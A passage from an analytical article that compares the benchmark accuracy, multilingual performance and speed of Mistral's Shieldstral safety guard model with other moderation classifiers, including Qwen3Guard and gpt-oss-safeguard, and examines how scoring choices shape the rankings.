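The two smallest guards in the table did far worse than the OpenAI models when the rules had exceptions or conditions. Both have 8 billion parameters, more than twice as many as Shieldstral. This is a reason to be cautious about using Shieldstral with a policy full of special definitions, although it was trained differently and might do better.

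An operator can test Shieldstral on a permissive policy with a few dozen examples. A security company could collect 50 requests that its researchers are allowed to make but a public chatbot should refuse. It would run each request twice, once with an instruction and question written for the researchers and once with those written for the public. The company should count Shieldstral as correct on a request only if the model passes it for the researchers and flags it for the public. The company would also need some requests that are forbidden to everyone, because otherwise a model that passes anything labelled as security research would get a perfect score.

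## Accuracy on standard benchmarks beside fixed-category guards

Many operators need only ordinary moderation, based on a conventional idea of harm. In the published scores, Shieldstral is about level with the best fixed-category guards on text and ahead of them on images, even though it takes its rule from the request and they are trained on a single taxonomy. Its margins on text, however, depend heavily on how the scores are counted.

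### Text

Mistral's paper, *Shieldstral*, covers 13 public text benchmarks, five of which label both prompts and responses, for a total of 18 test sets. Shieldstral averaged an F1 of 84.9%, the same as gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, which had beaten it on unfamiliar policies. Among guards with fixed categories, Qwen3Guard-8B averaged 84.0% and Llama Guard 4 averaged 69.1%, according to The Decoder. Nemotron 3.5 reached 83.3% and ShieldGemma 54.7%.

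The model card from Mistral lists 15 of the 18 sets. These seven include several that Shieldstral lost:

| Test set | Shieldstral | gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | Qwen3Guard-8B | Nemotron 3.5 | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, prompts | 84.1% | 79.8% | 75.6% | 72.2% | 51.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation, prompts | 81.4% | 84.0% | 74.7% | 74.7% | 73.9% |
| WildGuard, prompts | 88.1% | 87.3% | 88.2% | 84.4% | 74.3% |
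| Aegis v2, responses | 87.2% | 75.2% | 86.2% | 84.9% | 64.7% |
| BeaverTails, responses | 85.0% | 83.8% | 85.9% | 83.3% | 69.8% |
| RTP-LX, prompts | 70.3% | 83.9% | 67.3% | 86.1% | 43.9% |
| RTP-LX, responses | 93.5% | 94.6% | 93.9% | 95.9% | 66.5% |

Of the six guards on the card, Shieldstral came first on four of the 15 sets and second on eight, so its high average comes mostly from ranking near the top. It tied with gpt-oss-safeguard overall, but their scores differed widely on some sets. Shieldstral was 12 points ahead on Aegis v2 responses and nearly 14 points behind on RTP-LX prompts.

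SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompts contain only harmful requests, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100% on them. Shieldstral's 99.4% on HarmBench prompts is therefore good evidence that it catches blatant requests, but it doesn't show how often the model flags harmless ones. The averages are also a poor guide to performance on adversarial input, which can reduce reliability, according to the model card.

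None of these comparisons isolates the effect of dropping the taxonomy, because the guards also differ in size, starting model and training data. A clean test would train the same base model on the same examples with a fixed set of outputs, but Mistral reports no such version. The closest evidence is a comparison of versions trained with and without the synthetic examples for separating similar policies. On validation prompts from Aegis v2, F1 was 88.5% without these examples and 87.1% with them. The final merged model scored 88.0%, so learning finer distinctions seems to have lowered F1 on ordinary moderation by about half a point.

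### Refusals and images

On refusal detection, Mistral compared Shieldstral with several guards, including two that have a dedicated output for refusals, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard:

| Test set | Shieldstral | gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | Qwen3Guard-8B | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 90.3% | 93.9% | 90.1% | 88.6% |
| XSTest | 94.6% | 94.9% | 92.6% | 92.5% |
| PolyGuard (multilingual) | 89.5% | 92.3% | 89.3% | 89.6% |

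Shieldstral roughly matched the two fixed-category guards, and gpt-oss-safeguard beat all three on every benchmark. On these benchmarks, a yes-or-no question evidently works about as well as an output built for fixed categories.

Shieldstral's lead was larger on images. It averaged 83.8% over three benchmarks, compared with 77.6% for OmniGuard and 71.6% for LlavaGuard, a 7-billion-parameter image guard. On VLGuard, which pairs images with text, it scored 97.7% to OmniGuard's 88.5%. On UnsafeBench, it scored 81.8% to OmniGuard's 72.6%.

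On the third benchmark, which the LlavaGuard team created, LlavaGuard scored 81.4%, Shieldstral 72.0% and OmniGuard 71.7%. Some of that benchmark's images were no longer available, so the scores cover only part of it. Llama Guard 4 scored between 21.9% and 59.9% across the three benchmarks. *Shieldstral* attributes the weak results of Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron 3.5 on images without text to their focus on conversations, so part of Shieldstral's lead comes from testing these models outside their main purpose.

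### Languages

Shieldstral's clearest weakness is in prompts outside the major languages. On RTP-LX, a test of toxic language in 28 languages, its F1 on prompts was 70.3%, about 16 points below Nemotron 3.5. *Shieldstral* also breaks down the scores on RTP-LX and PolyGuard by language:

| Language | Shieldstral, prompts | Nemotron 3.5, prompts | Shieldstral, responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.4% | 88.7% | 88.4% |
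| Spanish | 86.8% | 85.5% | 87.8% |
| Chinese | 83.5% | 87.7% | 82.8% |
| Arabic | 77.9% | 83.1% | 87.1% |
| Indonesian | 55.5% | 77.0% | 94.1% |
| Other languages | 68.7% | 83.7% | 88.5% |

Mistral lists twelve languages for the model, including Arabic but not Indonesian. The score of 94.1% on Indonesian responses suggests that the model can read the language well enough, so the problem may be how toxic a short prompt must be before the model flags it. A lower threshold might then improve the score on those prompts, though Mistral reports results only at 0.5. On PolyGuard prompts, which cover 17 languages, Shieldstral had the best score on the model card, at 84.6%.

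An operator with Indonesian users should test the model on those users' messages before relying on it. Mistral says it is still working on multilingual coverage.

### Strict or loose

Mistral scores Qwen3Guard in strict mode, where "controversial" counts as unsafe, and in loose mode, where it counts as safe, then averages the two scores. This avoids favouring either mode, but no operator would get the averaged result.

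According to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard model scores 68.9% on ToxicChat in strict mode and 82.8% in loose mode. On OpenAI's dataset, it scores 68.8% and 81.3%. By Mistral's averages, Shieldstral leads by 8.5 points on ToxicChat and 6.7 points on OpenAI's dataset. Against the loose-mode scores, it would lead by 1.3 and 0.1 points.

Averaging Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes matters most on RTP-LX prompts. The Qwen team reports 85.0% in strict mode, on a wider range of languages than Mistral used, and its scores by language imply about 49% in loose mode. Mistral's average of 67.3% puts Qwen3Guard slightly below Shieldstral, but in strict mode it would score nearly 15 points above Shieldstral.

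*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) presents a competing guard that checks responses as the main model writes them. Its table lists average scores on six English response benchmarks of 83.57% for Qwen3Guard-8B, in strict mode only, and 82.52% for Shieldstral. The paper takes Qwen3Guard's scores from the Qwen team's report and Shieldstral's from Mistral's paper, so the comparison is not an independent check of either.

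The next table shows how much the choice of mode matters. Except for the strict averages, the Qwen3Guard figures for responses are calculated from the Qwen team's scores on the same six benchmarks.

| Guard and mode | Seven English prompt sets | Six English response sets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 86.2% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 86.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, average of the two | 86.3% | 82.9% |
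| Qwen3Guard-8B, better mode on each set | 90.0% | 83.9% |
| Shieldstral | 88.9% | 82.5% |

On prompts, Shieldstral scores higher than Qwen's guard in either of the guard's modes, as long as the same mode is used for every test set. It loses only if someone picks the better mode for each set after seeing the scores, as the Qwen team does for its headline average. Picking this way inflates the guard's score, because an operator has to choose a mode before knowing the right answers.

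On responses, Qwen3Guard's lead comes entirely from one benchmark, SafeRLHF, where Qwen3Guard scores 70.5% in strict mode and Shieldstral scores 62.0%. Without that benchmark, Shieldstral would lead 86.6% to 86.2%. SafeRLHF is Shieldstral's lowest text result and one of the three sets missing from the model card.

The Qwen team publishes separate strict and loose scores for 16 of Mistral's 18 text sets. Using only the strict scores for those 16, instead of averaging strict and loose, would raise Qwen3Guard's overall average from 84.0% to about 85.2%, with the other two sets unchanged. That would erase Shieldstral's lead of 0.9 points. The two guards are best treated as equal on ordinary text, although Shieldstral is less than half the size.

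### Agreement with each benchmark's rules

A guard can lose points on a benchmark only because its definitions differ from the benchmark's. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 benchmark errors made by an intermediate version of their guard. They judged 66.6% to be genuine errors, 19.4% to involve a wrong benchmark label and 18.1% to involve a disagreement about policy, with some errors counted twice. Using their own policy as the standard probably favoured their guard, but the leading guards are a point apart, so even half as many disputed cases would matter.

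They also left RTP-LX out of their tests. Insults and slurs count as harmful in RTP-LX, while under their policy a rude response is safe if it gives no harmful help. So Shieldstral's worst multilingual result is on a test that another developer considers irrelevant to its product. But a forum operator may mainly need to catch insults.

Guards often do best on tests from their own makers. LlavaGuard won on its own benchmark, OpenAI's guard won on OpenAI's dataset, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 narrowly won on prompts from Nvidia's Aegis v2. But gpt-oss-safeguard beat Qwen3Guard on the Qwen team's own test of responses.

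Shieldstral may have benefited from familiarity with the datasets too. Mistral states that it kept all the test examples out of training, which rules out memorised answers, but a model can still learn a dataset's labelling patterns from other examples with labels from the same source. Mistral set the strictness of its training instructions separately for each source, and it compared candidate versions of the model partly by their scores on Aegis v2's validation set. A new operator's labels won't have influenced the model in these ways.

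HaloGuard 2.0's developers went further. They used its errors on the six response benchmarks as seeds for new training examples and chose its thresholds on the same benchmarks. Its average of 83.63%, the highest in their table, therefore predicts performance on new data less reliably than the scores of guards without such tuning.

### An independent run

The safe-or-unsafe results on JudiBench from He and colleagues come from outside Mistral, but Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin published a much broader outside test in September 2026, in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*. They ran 35 open guards themselves, including Shieldstral and their own 0.6-billion-parameter model for Russian and English. They used 44 text datasets in 19 groups, of which 16 groups were public and three were their own. They prompted each guard in its published format.

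For a dataset with both harmful and harmless items, the researchers took the harmonic mean of two rates: the share of harmful items caught and the share of harmless items passed. Unlike F1, this measure does not change with the proportion of violations in the test. They combined the datasets in each group in the same way, then took the geometric mean of the 19 group scores.

| Guard | Parameters | Overall score, 0 to 1 | Median time per check |
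|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 8 billion | 0.7641 | 71.79 ms |
| SingGuard-2B | 2 billion | 0.7552 | 53.35 ms |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6 billion | 0.7432 | 14.30 ms |
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | 0.7420 | 14.71 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 8 billion | 0.7258 | 152.71 ms |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 4 billion | 0.6871 | 54.90 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 0.6305 | 86.19 ms |

Shieldstral came fourth, both overall and on the 16 public groups alone, where HiveTraceGuard-Pro fell behind it. The top two guards both accept policies at run time, which is further evidence that a guard can do so without losing accuracy on standard tests. The run did not include gpt-oss-safeguard or any images, so it does not test whether Shieldstral ties with gpt-oss-safeguard or leads on images.

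The ranking near the top is fragile because the overall score is a geometric mean, which falls sharply when one group score is very low. Shieldstral scored 0.192 on the RTP-LX group. If it had matched SingGuard-2B's 0.435 there, its overall score would have been about 0.775, the highest. One of the four datasets in that group, the English responses, has only 26 harmless examples, so changing a few verdicts could move a guard several places in the ranking.

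Shieldstral's low score on OR-Bench, 0.377, is more worrying for operators. This group includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous. If Shieldstral did worse on those prompts than on the rest of the group, it wrongly flagged between 62% and 77% of them. Qwen3Guard-8B scored slightly lower, at 0.341, but YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B reached 0.870, so the problem is avoidable. A more lenient instruction might also reduce Shieldstral's false alarms.

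Some of the scores Oblakov and colleagues measured differ a lot from Mistral's. On ToxicChat, they found an F1 of 61% for Shieldstral, while Mistral had reported 84.1%. They used 5,083 messages and Mistral used 2,853, and a lower share of violations in the larger set could explain much of the gap. Other guards' scores fell too, and Shieldstral was still the best of the 15 guards in their detailed comparison.

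On Aegis v2 prompts, the two runs gave similar scores, 85% and 86.2%. On responses, Shieldstral's F1 was 81% in the outside run and 87.2% in Mistral's. Oblakov and colleagues gave each guard the response as if a user had written it, without the request it answered. A response such as "Yes, mix them in equal parts" can be harmless or dangerous depending on the question, so their response scores are a poor guide to how the guards would perform in a chatbot.

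Shieldstral has a clearer advantage in speed. Its median time was 14.71 milliseconds, less than a tenth of the 152.71 milliseconds that Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B took. Model size explains only part of the difference, since even the smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, took 37.18 milliseconds. This is probably because it generates a verdict and a category, while Shieldstral generates one token.

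These times are for one request at a time, so they do not show how many messages a busy server could handle. They also depend on the set-up, so the ratios within the run are more useful than the absolute times. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's median rose from 14.30 to 32.75 milliseconds when its makers ran it with different server settings. At the speeds measured in the run, an operator could put ten questions to Shieldstral, one after another, in slightly less time than Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B needs to check once against its whole list of categories.
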